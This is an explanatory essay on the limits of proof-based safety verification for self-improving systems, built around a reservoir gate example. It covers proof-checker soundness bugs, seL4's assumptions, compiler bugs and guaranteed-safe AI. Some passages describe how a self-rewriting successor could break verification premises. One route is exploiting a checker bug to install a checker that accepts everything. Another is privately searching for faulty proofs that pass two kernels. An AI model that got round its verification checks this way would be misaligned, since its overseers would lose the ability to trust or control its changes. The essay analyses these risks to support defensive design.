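A system that keeps improving also needs a supply of changes that it can approve. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets two conditions for a gate that reviews an endless series of changes. The probabilities of accepting an unsafe change must have a finite sum over the whole series, and the probabilities of accepting a good change must have an infinite sum. A test suite that indefinitely passes 1 in 1,000 unsafe changes fails the first condition. If the designers tighten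 the tests so that both probabilities halve each time, starting at one half for good changes, the gate can expect to accept only one good change in total. A gate that requires proofs from true premises never accepts an unsafe change, so it meets the first condition. Meeting the second depends on whether the system keeps finding improvements that it can prove safe, and none of the impossibility theorems settles whether it will.

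### Why a consistent theory is enough

Suppose the designers do have a proof of Safe(P) in a theory T. For the conclusion to be true, one would expect to need a sound theory, and the Gödel machine's target theorems did seem to require one. But Kang and Kim show that for a statement of this form, consistency is enough, provided that T contains some basic arithmetic:

1. Suppose T proves Safe(P), but Safe(P) is false.
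2. Then there is a particular input x₀ with which P breaks the specification within a particular number of steps, s₀.
3. That run is a finite calculation, and T can reproduce any finite calculation. So T proves Viol(P, x₀, s₀).
4. T also proves Safe(P), which implies that Viol(P, x₀, s₀) is false.
5. T has now proved a statement and its negation, so it is inconsistent.

If T is consistent, every safety theorem it proves is true. This generalizes the five-minute argument that let one chocolate program accept the next.

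If T is consistent, its safety theorems are true even if T is wrong about other things. For example, Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" is a consistent theory with a false axiom, and all its safety theorems are true. But its theorems about what will eventually happen can be false. Consider a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and opens the gate when it finds one. The theory proves that the gate will eventually open, but it never will. Similarly, designers who use the inaccessible cardinals in Fallenstein and Kumar's work to prove a safety theorem don't have to believe that such cardinals exist, only that assuming them doesn't lead to a contradiction.

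The argument doesn't extend to axioms about the weather. If T includes the 2 m limit on inflow, a storm can still make one of its theorems false, because T can't reproduce a flood the way it can reproduce a calculation. The designers can move the limit out of the axioms and into the theorem, which becomes "for every series of inflows within the limit, the calculated level never exceeds 10 m". If the model uses whole centimetres and short time steps, this is a claim about finite calculations, so a consistent theory can't prove it if it's false. The theorem doesn't address whether the real inflow stays within the limit.

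### Four places where risk remains

Kang and Kim list four conditions that must hold before a proof that a checker has accepted can guarantee that the deployed system is safe:

- The checker is sound. Otherwise it may have accepted something that isn't a proof in T.
- T is consistent. Otherwise it proves Safe(P) for every program, including one that sends LOCK immediately.
- The mathematical definitions express what people meant. If the definition of Viol mentions only LOCK, a program that shuts the gate with the ordinary command and never reopens it is "safe".
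- The model matches the deployed system. If the model's only input is the gauge, but the real controller also obeys a maintenance laptop, somebody could use the laptop to send LOCK without contradicting the theorem.

The soundness of the checker and the consistency of T are also Π₁ statements. One invalid proof that the checker accepts would refute the first, and one contradiction in T would refute the second, but no number of successes establishes either. A proof of safety therefore replaces one Π₁ statement, Safe(P), with others. Kang and Kim consider this a good exchange because Safe(P) is a new claim for every program, while every proof in T relies on the same claim that T is consistent, and people have studied that kind of claim for a century.

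No calculation can settle whether the definitions and the model are right. The theory links the model to the machine by definition, so no proof within it can reveal an error in that link. Somebody has to compare the model with the machine, and do so again for each deployed system.

The fourth condition combines two of the six premises that a self-modifying system needs, the computer and the environment. Kang and Kim's list leaves out the successor's reasoning because they start from a finished proof about a given program. If that program acts on its own proofs in a theory T′, the proof of Safe(P) will usually have to establish that T′ is consistent. T can't prove this if T′ is the same theory, so the designers must either trust a theory that proves T′ consistent or find a proof that doesn't depend on the program's reasoning.

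## Trusting the proof checker and the model of the computer

Engineers have tested proof checkers, compilers and operating systems for decades, and the faults they recorded are evidence of how reliable the premises about the checker and the computer are.

### Lean's three axioms

Lean's logic is a type theory, in which every object has a type. A statement is a type, and a proof of it is an expression of that type. To check a proof of "the wall holds", the kernel works out the expression's type and compares it with "the wall holds".

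This kind of type theory is closely related to set theory, though it may look unfamiliar to people who learned mathematics from set theory. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner that translates ZFC into this kind of type theory. Werner also translated a version of the type theory back into ZFC with a series of inaccessible cardinals, the same sort of assumption that Fallenstein and Kumar needed. A contradiction in that version would therefore produce a contradiction in ZFC with those cardinals.

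Ordinary mathematics in Lean adds three axioms to the built-in rules. They are the only ones that the sample settings of Comparator, a tool from Lean for judging proofs, permit:

- `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. A proof can then replace "the level is at most 10 m" with "the level does not exceed 10 m" wherever it occurs.
- `Quot.sound` lets a proof treat related objects as one object. For example, 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction.
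- `Classical.choice` lets a proof pick a member of any type that has one, even if nobody knows how to find it. Together with the other two axioms, it implies that every statement is either true or false. A proof can then consider the case where a program stops and the case where it runs forever, without settling which is the real one.

Mathematicians have used equivalent principles for about a century, and a proof of Safe(P) needs them only to be consistent. A fourth axiom is a more likely source of trouble. Any Lean file can declare new axioms, including "a threshold of 9 m is safe", and a proof that uses this axiom is valid. Lean also treats the placeholder `sorry`, which marks an unfinished step, as an axiom that proves anything. Lean can list every axiom that a theorem depends on, so anyone who reads the list can easily detect this kind of cheating.

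### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by 1 when odd. For example, starting from 6, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, who had built the reflection software for HOL4 with Fallenstein, published a "disproof" produced with the help of AI. It had no unfinished steps, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs, accepted it.

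The disproof was wrong. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces its acceptance to two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel simplifies certain complicated definitions of types before checking them. Some arguments dropped out during the simplification, so the kernel never checked them. The old version of nanoda checked those arguments, but it failed to check a name in a different kind of expression. The disproof passed both checkers because it put an expression that the old nanoda wrongly accepted inside an argument that Lean's kernel skipped.

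Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, from which every other statement follows. With such a proof, a successor at the reservoir could have had any threshold approved. The mistake was in the program that applies Lean's rules, not in Lean's axioms.

Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report, and nanoda's developer had fixed the other bug a week earlier. The Lean team then made the kernel's check on such definitions stricter, added the exploit to a public set of tests, and began tracking new versions of nanoda daily. Kumar believes the timing of the two bugs was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

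In 2026, people using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 also found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, a proof checker formerly called Coq. That July, Patrick Hulin, with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found another bug in Lean's kernel that could make it accept a proof of False. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), an attacker could exploit the bug only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted, and Comparator was unaffected.

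### Independent kernels or smaller ones

De Moura, who created Lean, thinks the July episode supports independent checking, because a false proof had to exploit a different bug in each of two programs to get past both. People must keep both programs up to date, though. Some commenters suggested restricting the feature that the exploit needed, which lets a program send definitions straight to Lean's kernel. But a determined attacker could get around that restriction by writing Lean's compiled files directly or altering the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad input by itself, in its own process.

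Lean can separate the kernel in this way because it stores each proof as an object that another program can read. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* list this as an important advantage, since someone can check the proof later or on another machine. They also describe ways to limit the resources this takes, such as storing repeated parts only once.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubts that proof objects are worth the memory they take up. In Paulson's preferred design, a program can create a theorem only by calling the rules of inference, so it doesn't need to keep the proof afterwards. Paulson compares storing the proof to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, and in July stored proofs failed as a safeguard too.

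Paulson, who created the rival checker Isabelle, also blames the size of Lean's kernel, which has complicated type definitions built in. Isabelle's developers instead derive such definitions from a few basic axioms, outside the kernel. This takes much more effort, but a mistake in that work can't lead to a contradiction. Paulson admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle, a verified version of HOL Light.

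When Paulson published this on 30 July, he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. Two days later de Moura reported that an AI system at OpenAI had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. A deliberate search found these mistakes, and nobody had believed a false theorem because of them, so they don't quite refute Paulson. But nanoda would probably have stopped an attack that used any of them.

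A designer can use both a small kernel and a check that runs in a separate process. The separate process seems more important for a system that approves its own successors, because whoever wrote the proof may also have supplied programs that run alongside the checker. If a theorem exists only inside the program that made it, anyone who wants to recheck it has to rerun that program.

A second kernel protects better against accidents than against a search for weaknesses. Suppose each of two kernels wrongly accepts 1 in 1,000 faulty proofs, for unrelated reasons. About 1 in a million faulty proofs will then pass both. But a successor with copies of both kernels could generate a billion faulty proofs, test them privately and find about a thousand that pass both.

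Counting kernels can also overstate how many are independent. The Lean Kernel Arena, which runs checkers on a common set of tests, listed more than a dozen in late 2026. Three of them, written in Rust, Lean and x86 assembly language, had identical scores in every category, so they may share a design and therefore mistakes. The Arena's timings also suggest that checking a proof twice need not be slow, since nanoda took 16 minutes and the fastest checker took just over one.

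Another option is to prove the kernel correct. Mario Carneiro's lean4lean project is formalising Lean's type theory in Lean and proving that a kernel follows its rules. The proof of consistency doesn't yet cover the part of the theory involved in the July bug, and lean4lean's checker had the same bug because Carneiro had adapted that part of its code from Lean's kernel. De Moura expects that trying to finish the proof would have exposed the bug. A different checker should confirm the finished proof, since a faulty kernel might accept a faulty proof of its own correctness.

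### Checking a Lean proof in practice

The Xena Project recommends four checks on Lean code written by AI. One is whether the formal theorem matches the intended one. The others concern compiling, axioms and kernels, and a person or program can carry them out in this order:

1. Compile the code inside a sandbox, which keeps it away from the rest of the computer, because unknown code could delete files. This may need a large machine. The Xena Project ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and made no claims about it until Anthropic provided access to a computer with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.
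2. List the axioms that the final theorem depends on. Reject the proof if it uses a placeholder for a missing step, or any axiom beyond the standard three that nobody has agreed to.
3. Export the finished proof and check it with Lean's kernel in a separate process, then with an independent kernel. Use the latest version of each.

Comparator automates much of this. The user puts the theorem's statement in one file and the untrusted proof in another, and lists the permitted axioms. The sample settings leave nanoda off, but the online version now runs it by default. In November 2026 many of the papers in OpenAI's October release had still not passed all four checks, because nobody had done the work. The Xena Project had no reason to expect failures.

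An old gate program could follow the same procedure for each successor, writing the statement to be proved and leaving only the proof to the successor. It would still rely on the software that translates readable Lean into the kernel's language. The Ethereum Foundation points out that a bug in this software couldn't make the kernel accept a proof of False, but could lead it to check a valid proof of the wrong statement.

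### What the seL4 proofs assume

Once a checker has accepted a proof about a program, the program still has to run on something. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls memory and keeps programs apart. (It has nothing to do with the kernel of a proof checker.) Its developers used Isabelle to prove that about 10,000 lines of its code in the C programming language do exactly what a specification describes. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions:

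- Assembly code: about 340 hand-written lines on ARM processors, mainly for entering and leaving the microkernel, are correct.
- Hardware: the chip behaves as the model predicts, nobody has tampered with it, and it stays within its operating conditions.
- Hardware management: the code handles the processor's caches, which hold copies of recently used data, correctly, and they don't affect what the microkernel does.
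- Boot code: about 1,200 lines load the microkernel properly and put it into the right starting state.
- Virtual memory: the developers have thought of every condition that the microkernel must meet for its own memory to behave normally. They have proved the conditions on their list, but no checker can tell them whether the list is complete.
- Direct memory access: no disk controller, network card or other device overwrites the microkernel's memory.
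- Side channels: the model includes every route by which secrets could leak. This matters only for the proof of confidentiality, and the developers know that it is false, because the model leaves out leaks through timing.

The proofs also assume that higher-order logic is consistent and that Isabelle checked them correctly, but the developers consider the other assumptions much more likely to cause problems. The list does not include the compiler, which turns C into instructions for the chip. On some processors, automatic tools prove that the compiler's output matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

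If the reservoir's controller ran on seL4, a faulty network card could change the stored threshold from 7 m to 9 m without contradicting any of the theorems. The card writes to memory directly, and the theorems assume that no device does this wrongly.

According to the developers of the seL4 microkernel, nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since they completed the proof in 2009, despite more than 15 years of tests and use. They have found small defects in every class of unverified code that the microkernel depends on, including the boot code, and in the assumptions about hardware and compilers.

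### Where bugs turned up in other verified software

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested 11 compilers over three years using Csmith, their tool that generates random C programs with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran all the versions and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

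They reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. One version of the GCC compiler, distributed with Ubuntu Linux, compiled a test of whether 1 is greater than 255 into code that returned true. A similar mistake could make a gate program compare its reading with its threshold incorrectly, even if the proof about its source code was correct.

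CompCert was the only compiler in the study with a machine-checked proof that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found six bugs that made CompCert silently produce wrong code, all in the unverified front end, which reads the C program. Two more bugs arose because the model of the PowerPC processor didn't limit the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert could produce one that didn't fit, though the next tool in the chain caught the error. The researchers also found a handful of crashes, but no bugs in CompCert's verified middle stages, despite testing it for about six years of processor time. All the other compilers had bugs in those stages. After the reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end.

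The study also gives some support for using independent kernels. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a test program. However, Csmith generated its programs randomly, whereas the Collatz disproof combined the weaknesses of two particular checkers.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three systems that keep data consistent across several computers: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. They read the code and specifications, fed the systems faulty network traffic and file operations, and tried bugs from each system on the others. They found 16 bugs:

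- Eleven were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk.
- Three were in the verification tools. Two of these could cause a tool to accept an incorrect program.
- Two were in specifications.

None of the bugs was in the verified protocols, although the researchers spent more than eight months on work that included looking for bugs there. Unverified systems of the same kind have many protocol bugs. The bugs in the shim layer came from wrong assumptions about the system's surroundings. Chapar's algorithm, for example, assumed that the network delivers each message once, but the code used a communication method that can lose or repeat messages. A repeated message could overwrite new data with old. In a reservoir with two controllers, the same fault could replace the latest gauge reading with yesterday's.

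Fonseca and colleagues warn against generalising too far from three research prototypes, but a more recent test had a similar result. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes, 2026) describes an attack on lean-zip, a file-compression program that AI agents had written and verified in Lean. A Claude agent ran the program about 106 million times on malformed files, without knowing that parts of it were verified. The agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It found that a file with an enormous size in its header could make the program run out of memory, because nobody had verified the code that reads the header.

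The agent also found a memory bug in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To reserve space for n bytes of data, the runtime added 24 to n. If n was the largest number the computer could store, the sum wrapped round to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes. A proof about lean-zip couldn't rule this out because it assumed the runtime was correct.

### Proofs about the program that actually runs

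One way to avoid relying on the compiler is to prove something about the binary, the bytes that the compiler outputs and the processor executes. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) does this for xv6, a small operating system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. It starts from the official formal model of RISC-V, an open processor design, and adds models of shared memory, a disk controller, other devices and power failures.

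Their proof covers much of what the seL4 proof assumes, including the boot code, the assembly code, the hardware's address tables and direct memory access by the disk. One theorem is that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can output only `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages. The theorem does not guarantee that the system will output anything. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran the system to confirm that it does respond.

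The researchers still have to trust the proof checker, Rocq, and their model of the whole computer. Their work exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official RISC-V model.

AI agents wrote much of the proof, which is about 1.6 million lines long and took 102 days. Rocq checks every step, so nobody needs to read them. This saves a great deal of work, but it also makes people unlikely to notice a step that exploits a bug in Rocq's kernel.

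x86 processors, which run most desktop computers and servers, are harder to model than RISC-V. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a proof that covers a Linux program on such a processor from start to finish. The same approach works for programs from any compiler or language. The disadvantage is that the proof applies only to one particular sequence of bytes. If the designers recompile the program with a new version of the compiler, they need to prove the theorem again for the new bytes.

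### 239 entry points and their conditions

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest set of such proofs so far, produced in October with the company Theorem. The proofs cover 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use for tasks such as reading images or compressed files. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs to find crashes. Each test starts at a particular entry point in a library.

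Claude turned these tests into theorems. Each theorem states that the compiled program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). Testing could never cover all these inputs, because their number has more than 150 million digits. The proofs cover 239 entry points and took a few weeks. They total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

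The theorems hold under conditions, which we can write out as premises. If those conditions aren't met, a library may still work perfectly, but the proof no longer gives any reason to expect it to.

| Premise | What could happen if it fails | Could a self-rewriting system change it? |
|---|---|---|
| The input is under 64 MB. | A larger file crashes the library. | Yes, by storing or sending more data |
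| The program enters the library at one of the 239 entry points, in the way the test does. | Another function fails, or the same functions fail in a different order. | Yes, by calling the library differently |
| The computer runs exactly the RISC-V binary in the theorem. | A new version, or one for another processor, contains a bug that the old one didn't. | Yes, by updating or recompiling it |
| The program runs as a single thread, one sequence of instructions. | Two threads change the same memory at the same time. | Yes, by adding a thread to save time |
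| Linux responds as the model describes. | The program receives a response that the proof never considered. | Yes, if it can update or reconfigure Linux |
| The program has the fixed amount of memory in the model. | A request for memory fails at an unexpected point. | Yes, by using the memory for something else |
| The processor follows the RISC-V model. | Any instruction may give a wrong result. | Partly, by moving to another machine or overheating this one |
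| Rocq's kernel accepted only valid proofs. | The theorem may be false. | Not for past proofs, but it could replace the checker for later ones |
| Rocq's logic is consistent. | Every statement has a proof, so the proofs are worthless. | No |

Anthropic's theorems also rule out only one important kind of failure, and only at the chosen entry points. A library that never crashes but reads every gauge file as 6 m would still satisfy their conclusions. Claude patched some of the bugs it found, and a theorem about the patched code doesn't protect anyone who still runs the old version.

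### Premises that a successor can break

For ordinary software, engineers can check most of these conditions when they install a program and again when they change it, but a self-rewriting system makes the changes itself. Suppose the gate program uses one of the verified libraries to read its log of gauge readings. At one reading an hour and 8 bytes a reading, the log would take more than 900 years to reach 64 MB. A successor might reasonably decide to take a reading every second, which is safer for the water. Its log would reach 64 MB in about 93 days, and after that the theorem would no longer cover the library, even though the library itself had not changed.

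The old program can prevent this by treating the theorem's conditions as part of the successor's specification. Anthropic's proof shows that the library won't crash if the conditions hold. The old program must also prove that the successor will keep them true. This is easy for some conditions. For example, a short piece of code can start a new log at 60 MB, and a proof can show that every call to the library goes through that code. The old program can also require the successor to use the same binary, a single thread and a fixed amount of memory.

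A proof that the successor can't alter Linux needs an invariant to avoid being circular, because Linux protects its own memory only as long as nobody has altered Linux. The invariant is that the protection is in place. It holds when the computer starts, and if it holds at one step, the successor can't break it at the next. The integrity theorem for the seL4 kernel, which shows that programs can't change data without permission, can supply that second part for programs running on top of seL4. The theorem doesn't cover a successor that has permission to replace seL4 itself. The old program would then need a new proof about the replacement, including its boot code and its handling of devices.

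The proof checker poses the hardest choice. In principle, an old program can approve a new checker without running into Löb's theorem, because it has to prove that the new checker accepts only correct derivations in T, not that the theorems of T are true. But the old checker has to verify that proof. If the old checker has a bug like the one in July, a successor could use an invalid proof to install a checker that accepts everything, and later proofs would offer no protection.

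The designers could put the checker on a separate machine that no successor can modify, but then the system can't repair the checker either, and a bug remains until somebody outside the system installs a patch. Lean's developers could respond within an hour in July because people had found the bug and had the authority to replace the kernel. If nobody had been able to change the checker, it would have kept accepting proofs of False.

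## Premises about the physical world

Even a perfect proof checker on a perfect computer could accept a safety proof for a plan that would flood a valley, because the proof is about a model of the valley, which may differ from the real one.

So far the reservoir's specification has assumed that the wall stands as long as the water stays at or below 10 m. An engineer could try to prove this too. Suppose the wall is a solid block of concrete 4 m thick. When the water reaches the top, it exerts a turning effect of about 1,640 kilonewton metres on each metre of the wall's length, which tends to tip the wall over its downstream edge. The wall's weight exerts an opposing turning effect of about 1,880 kilonewton metres. This is larger, so the wall stands, and the derivation from the laws of mechanics is valid.

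In this model the water touches only the wall's upstream face. If water seeps underneath, it also pushes the wall upwards. If the pressure under the wall falls steadily from its full value at the upstream edge to zero at the downstream edge, the water's turning effect rises to about 2,160 and the wall tips over. The laws and the arithmetic are still correct, but the premise that water touches only the upstream face is false.

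### From a theorem to an event

A theorem about the model rules out a flood in the valley only if the two correspond in the following ways:

- The valley's actual starting state matches one of the model's initial states.
- Whenever the valley changes, the model permits a matching change.
- Every real flood matches a state that the model counts as bad.

If all these conditions hold, the valley's history matches a run of the model, and the theorem covers every run. Seepage violates the second condition, and measuring the water by its average height violates the third if wind can tilt the surface.

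As with the model of a computer, no proof inside the theory can establish these conditions. The proof would be identical for a second valley with the same recorded figures but a broken gauge. Adding the axiom "this model matches the valley" wouldn't help, because nothing in the theory would connect the symbols "matches" and "the valley" to anything real.

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement of research priorities in AI safety, defines verification as showing that a system meets its specification, and validation as ensuring that the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. A proof is a form of verification, and the people whose safety depends on the system need validation too.

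### Guaranteed safe AI

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) makes the boldest case for extending proofs to physical systems. It proposes that hardware, such as drones, DNA synthesisers and chips that run AI, should operate only after checking a proof that the action meets a formal specification. An untrusted AI system could find the proof, because checking one is easy. The checker for Metamath, a proof language, takes about 300 lines of Python. People would keep control of the specification, and no AI system, however intelligent, could do what is provably impossible.

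Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that nothing weaker than a proof is enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement has a proof from given axioms if it is true in every structure that satisfies those axioms. Computers have finitely many states, so they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a powerful AI system may find it. This is right for a finite machine with a complete description, though the proof might be too long for anyone to write down. For a valley protected by a flood wall, the lack of a proof shows only that the axioms permit a flood. Designers who leave the limit on inflow out of their axioms can't prove that the wall holds, but it may never rain hard enough to make the wall fail.

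Tegmark and Omohundro list several open problems involving physical hardware. Real hardware behaves only approximately like a computation, so somebody has to put a bound on the error and work out how it affects the machine's behaviour. Devices would need sensors for temperature, radiation, pressure and so on, ideally with a proof that these detect every physically possible attack. Attackers can also alter a camera's video, so designers need a way to calculate how far to trust several sensors that agree.

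Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a broader version that accepts limits on probabilities as well as outright proofs. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

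| Level | World model | What it might be at the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions are hidden in the training data. | A controller trained on past storms |
| 1 | A learned simulator that nobody can read | A neural network that predicts the next hour's level |
| 2 | A learned source of causal models, tested against models people made | AI-written rainfall models, compared with hydrologists' own |
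| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Rainfall and flow models that hydrologists have checked line by line |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of fundamental physics | A flow model derived from the laws that govern water molecules |
| 5 | None. The specification holds in every possible world. | "Never send LOCK", whatever the weather |

A single system can use a strong model of its own machinery and a weaker model of the people around it. Even at level 4, the proof connects two formal descriptions, a simple one and a detailed one, and only experiments can connect the detailed one to the valley. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that we could not tell from a perfect theory of physics whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on what human cells are like.

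If designers can't make a model exact, they can make it cautious, so that it allows everything the world might do and more. But if the reservoir's designers allow for 3 m of inflow an hour instead of 2 m, the highest safe threshold for opening the gate falls from 7.8 m to 6.8 m, and the town loses a metre of stored water. If they allow for more than 3 m an hour with no limit on how long it lasts, an open gate can't keep up, so no threshold can be proved safe.

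Dalrymple and colleagues also propose checking the model while the system runs, and switching to a simpler backup if observations contradict it. At the reservoir, a meter in the river could open the gate as soon as inflow exceeded 2 m an hour. In the storm that flooded the valley, which brought 3 m in an hour, this would have held the water at about 7.2 m. But the backup depends on the premise that inflow won't stay above 3 m an hour, the most the open gate can release. At 4 m an hour, the water would still rise 1 m an hour and go over the wall in 2.8 hours.

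Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complex for such proofs. A model can include uncertainty, which makes the guarantee correspondingly weaker. Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes them explicit. An AI system could be a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models are possible. The last reply is the weakest, because a model accurate enough to find one plan that works may be nowhere near accurate enough to show that nothing can go wrong.

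### Axioms taken from physics

A proof that starts from physics depends on the physics being right. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warns that the relevance of a safety proof "might go out the window when physics next gets revised". Dalrymple and colleagues think current theories are completely accurate in some domains, and would have the specification require the system to stay within those domains. This seems adequate for a reservoir, since a new theory of quantum gravity wouldn't change the water pressure on its wall. Some defenders go further and argue that the known laws, particle physics together with general relativity, already account for everything in ordinary human experience.

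They may be right, but knowing the laws doesn't mean anyone can derive the consequences. Nobody has worked out how water freezes from particle physics without also using measurements of real water. Engineers measure the strength of concrete by crushing samples, and a proof about the wall would have to rely on such measurements too. Most of its physical axioms would be measured figures, each with a tolerance.

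Omitting tolerances from axioms can make a theory inconsistent. Hydraulic engineers often treat water as incompressible, while acoustic engineers use the fact that sound travels through it at about 1,500 m a second. Sound travels by compressing the water, so its speed in an incompressible fluid would be infinite. A theory with both statements as exact axioms is therefore inconsistent and can prove any statement, including that any wall will hold. A safer axiom is that the pressure of 10 m of water changes water's density by less than 0.01%. Large models combine hundreds of such approximations from different fields, so the open problem about limits on error matters in practice.

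Some steps from fundamental laws to everyday ones also need assumptions that physicists can't fully derive. The best-known is molecular chaos, the assumption that two gas molecules about to collide have unrelated velocities. It leads to the familiar smooth behaviour of pressure and heat. Defenders of the programme would add such assumptions as axioms. Cryptographers already work this way. They have reduced the security of many systems to the single unproved assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Many people have tried to refute this assumption because so much depends on it.

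The defenders concede that this is risky against an adversary. The evidence for molecular chaos comes from gases whose molecules nobody had arranged. A machine that could set the velocity of every molecule could make a gas rush into one corner of its box without breaking the laws of motion. That isn't a likely threat, but other assumptions are easier to break on purpose. Chip designers usually treat every signal as a 0 or a 1. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack that exploits this assumption by hiding a capacitor, which stores charge, inside a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor, which eventually opens a back door. A century of weather records is decent evidence about next year's rain because the weather doesn't adapt to get around flood defenses. Ordinary experience is much weaker evidence for an axiom that a capable system would benefit from breaking.

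### Practical objections, and the case of DNA

Critics who accept all of this logic still doubt that it will produce strong guarantees soon, and they have several practical reasons.

Existing proofs about physical machines mostly cover only the software. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the program that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This addressed bugs in the code, but not parachute failure, dust or a faulty transistor. By one estimate, about 80% of the risk that a Mars mission fails comes from sources other than software. Defenders of proofs about physical systems reply that engineers have rarely designed such systems with proofs in mind, as they have some software. That is a reason to try, but the defenders have not yet given an example where it worked.

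Biology may be too complicated to model. Tegmark and Omohundro want molecule-designing AI systems to produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans", and DNA synthesisers to run only when given a proof of safety. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, with about two billion atoms. A human body has some 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to cause harm. Proving that a new sequence is harmless seems to need a simulation far beyond anything possible today.

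Defenders call this a caricature, since a synthesiser could instead check something much narrower, such as whether an order matches a known pathogen. Dalrymple and colleagues mention this narrow version, in the form of synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. But they also describe a system that would verify, for any sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit, using "the relationship between molecular structures and pathology" as its world model. The critics' objection applies to the second proposal but not the first.

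The narrow version compares each order with a list of pathogen sequences, all written as strings of letters, so a program can check it and a proof can cover every possible order. It would miss pathogens that are not on the list and harmless-looking pieces that a buyer joins together elsewhere. Biologists would have to maintain the list, and its adequacy would have to be assumed as a premise, because no proof about strings could support it.

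Nobody can measure most starting conditions in enough detail, either. In 2024 researchers at Google finished mapping a fragment of human brain, about a millionth of the whole, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes. A proof can sometimes avoid the need for such detail by covering every possible starting state. The reservoir's proof assumes that the water starts at or below 9.2 m, without specifying where each wave is. This method works badly for medicine, because the possible patients include people with fatal allergies to common foods, so hardly any substance could be proved safe for all of them.

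The critics also expected AI to speed up the proofs, but not to help with building the models or collecting the data until it was so advanced that the help came too late. AI has made the proofs easier to produce. However, Claude's proofs about software libraries started from a formal model of the processor, and nobody has a comparable model of a human cell.

Finally, a proof about a machine doesn't show that a given machine is the one it describes. A laboratory that buys a synthesiser with a valid proof still can't tell whether the circuits match the ones in the theorem, or whether somebody altered them on the way, unless it takes the machine apart or trusts an inspector who has. Customers of an online service can't even see the machine. The tamper sensors that Tegmark and Omohundro want would help, if engineers could build them.

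### A wall and a warning

How serious these difficulties are depends on the task. Suppose the gate program must release a lot of water while forty people are fishing from the river bank below. It first writes messages to persuade them to leave. The designers want two proofs, one that the wall stands when the water is at 10 m, and one that the messages get everyone off the bank.

| What the proof needs | The wall stands | The messages clear the bank |
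|---|---|---|
| Laws | Mechanics and the flow of water through soil | None that predict whether a given message will persuade a given person |
| Initial conditions | The wall's dimensions, its cracks and the ground beneath it | What each person believes, whom they trust and whether they have a phone |
| Measurements | Samples of concrete and pressure gauges under the wall | A count of the people, and their replies, which may be untrue |
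| Human response | Nobody digs under the wall or damages it | Everybody decides to go |

The wall's designers can assume the worst case, in which full water pressure acts under the whole base, so they don't need the difficult measurement of how much water seeps underneath. If they add a metre of concrete to make the wall 5 m thick, the water's turning effect is about 2,860 kilonewton metres, and the wall's weight resists with about 2,940. The wall could still slide, crack or fall in an earthquake. Each of these needs its own premise, but engineers can add margins against them in much the same way.

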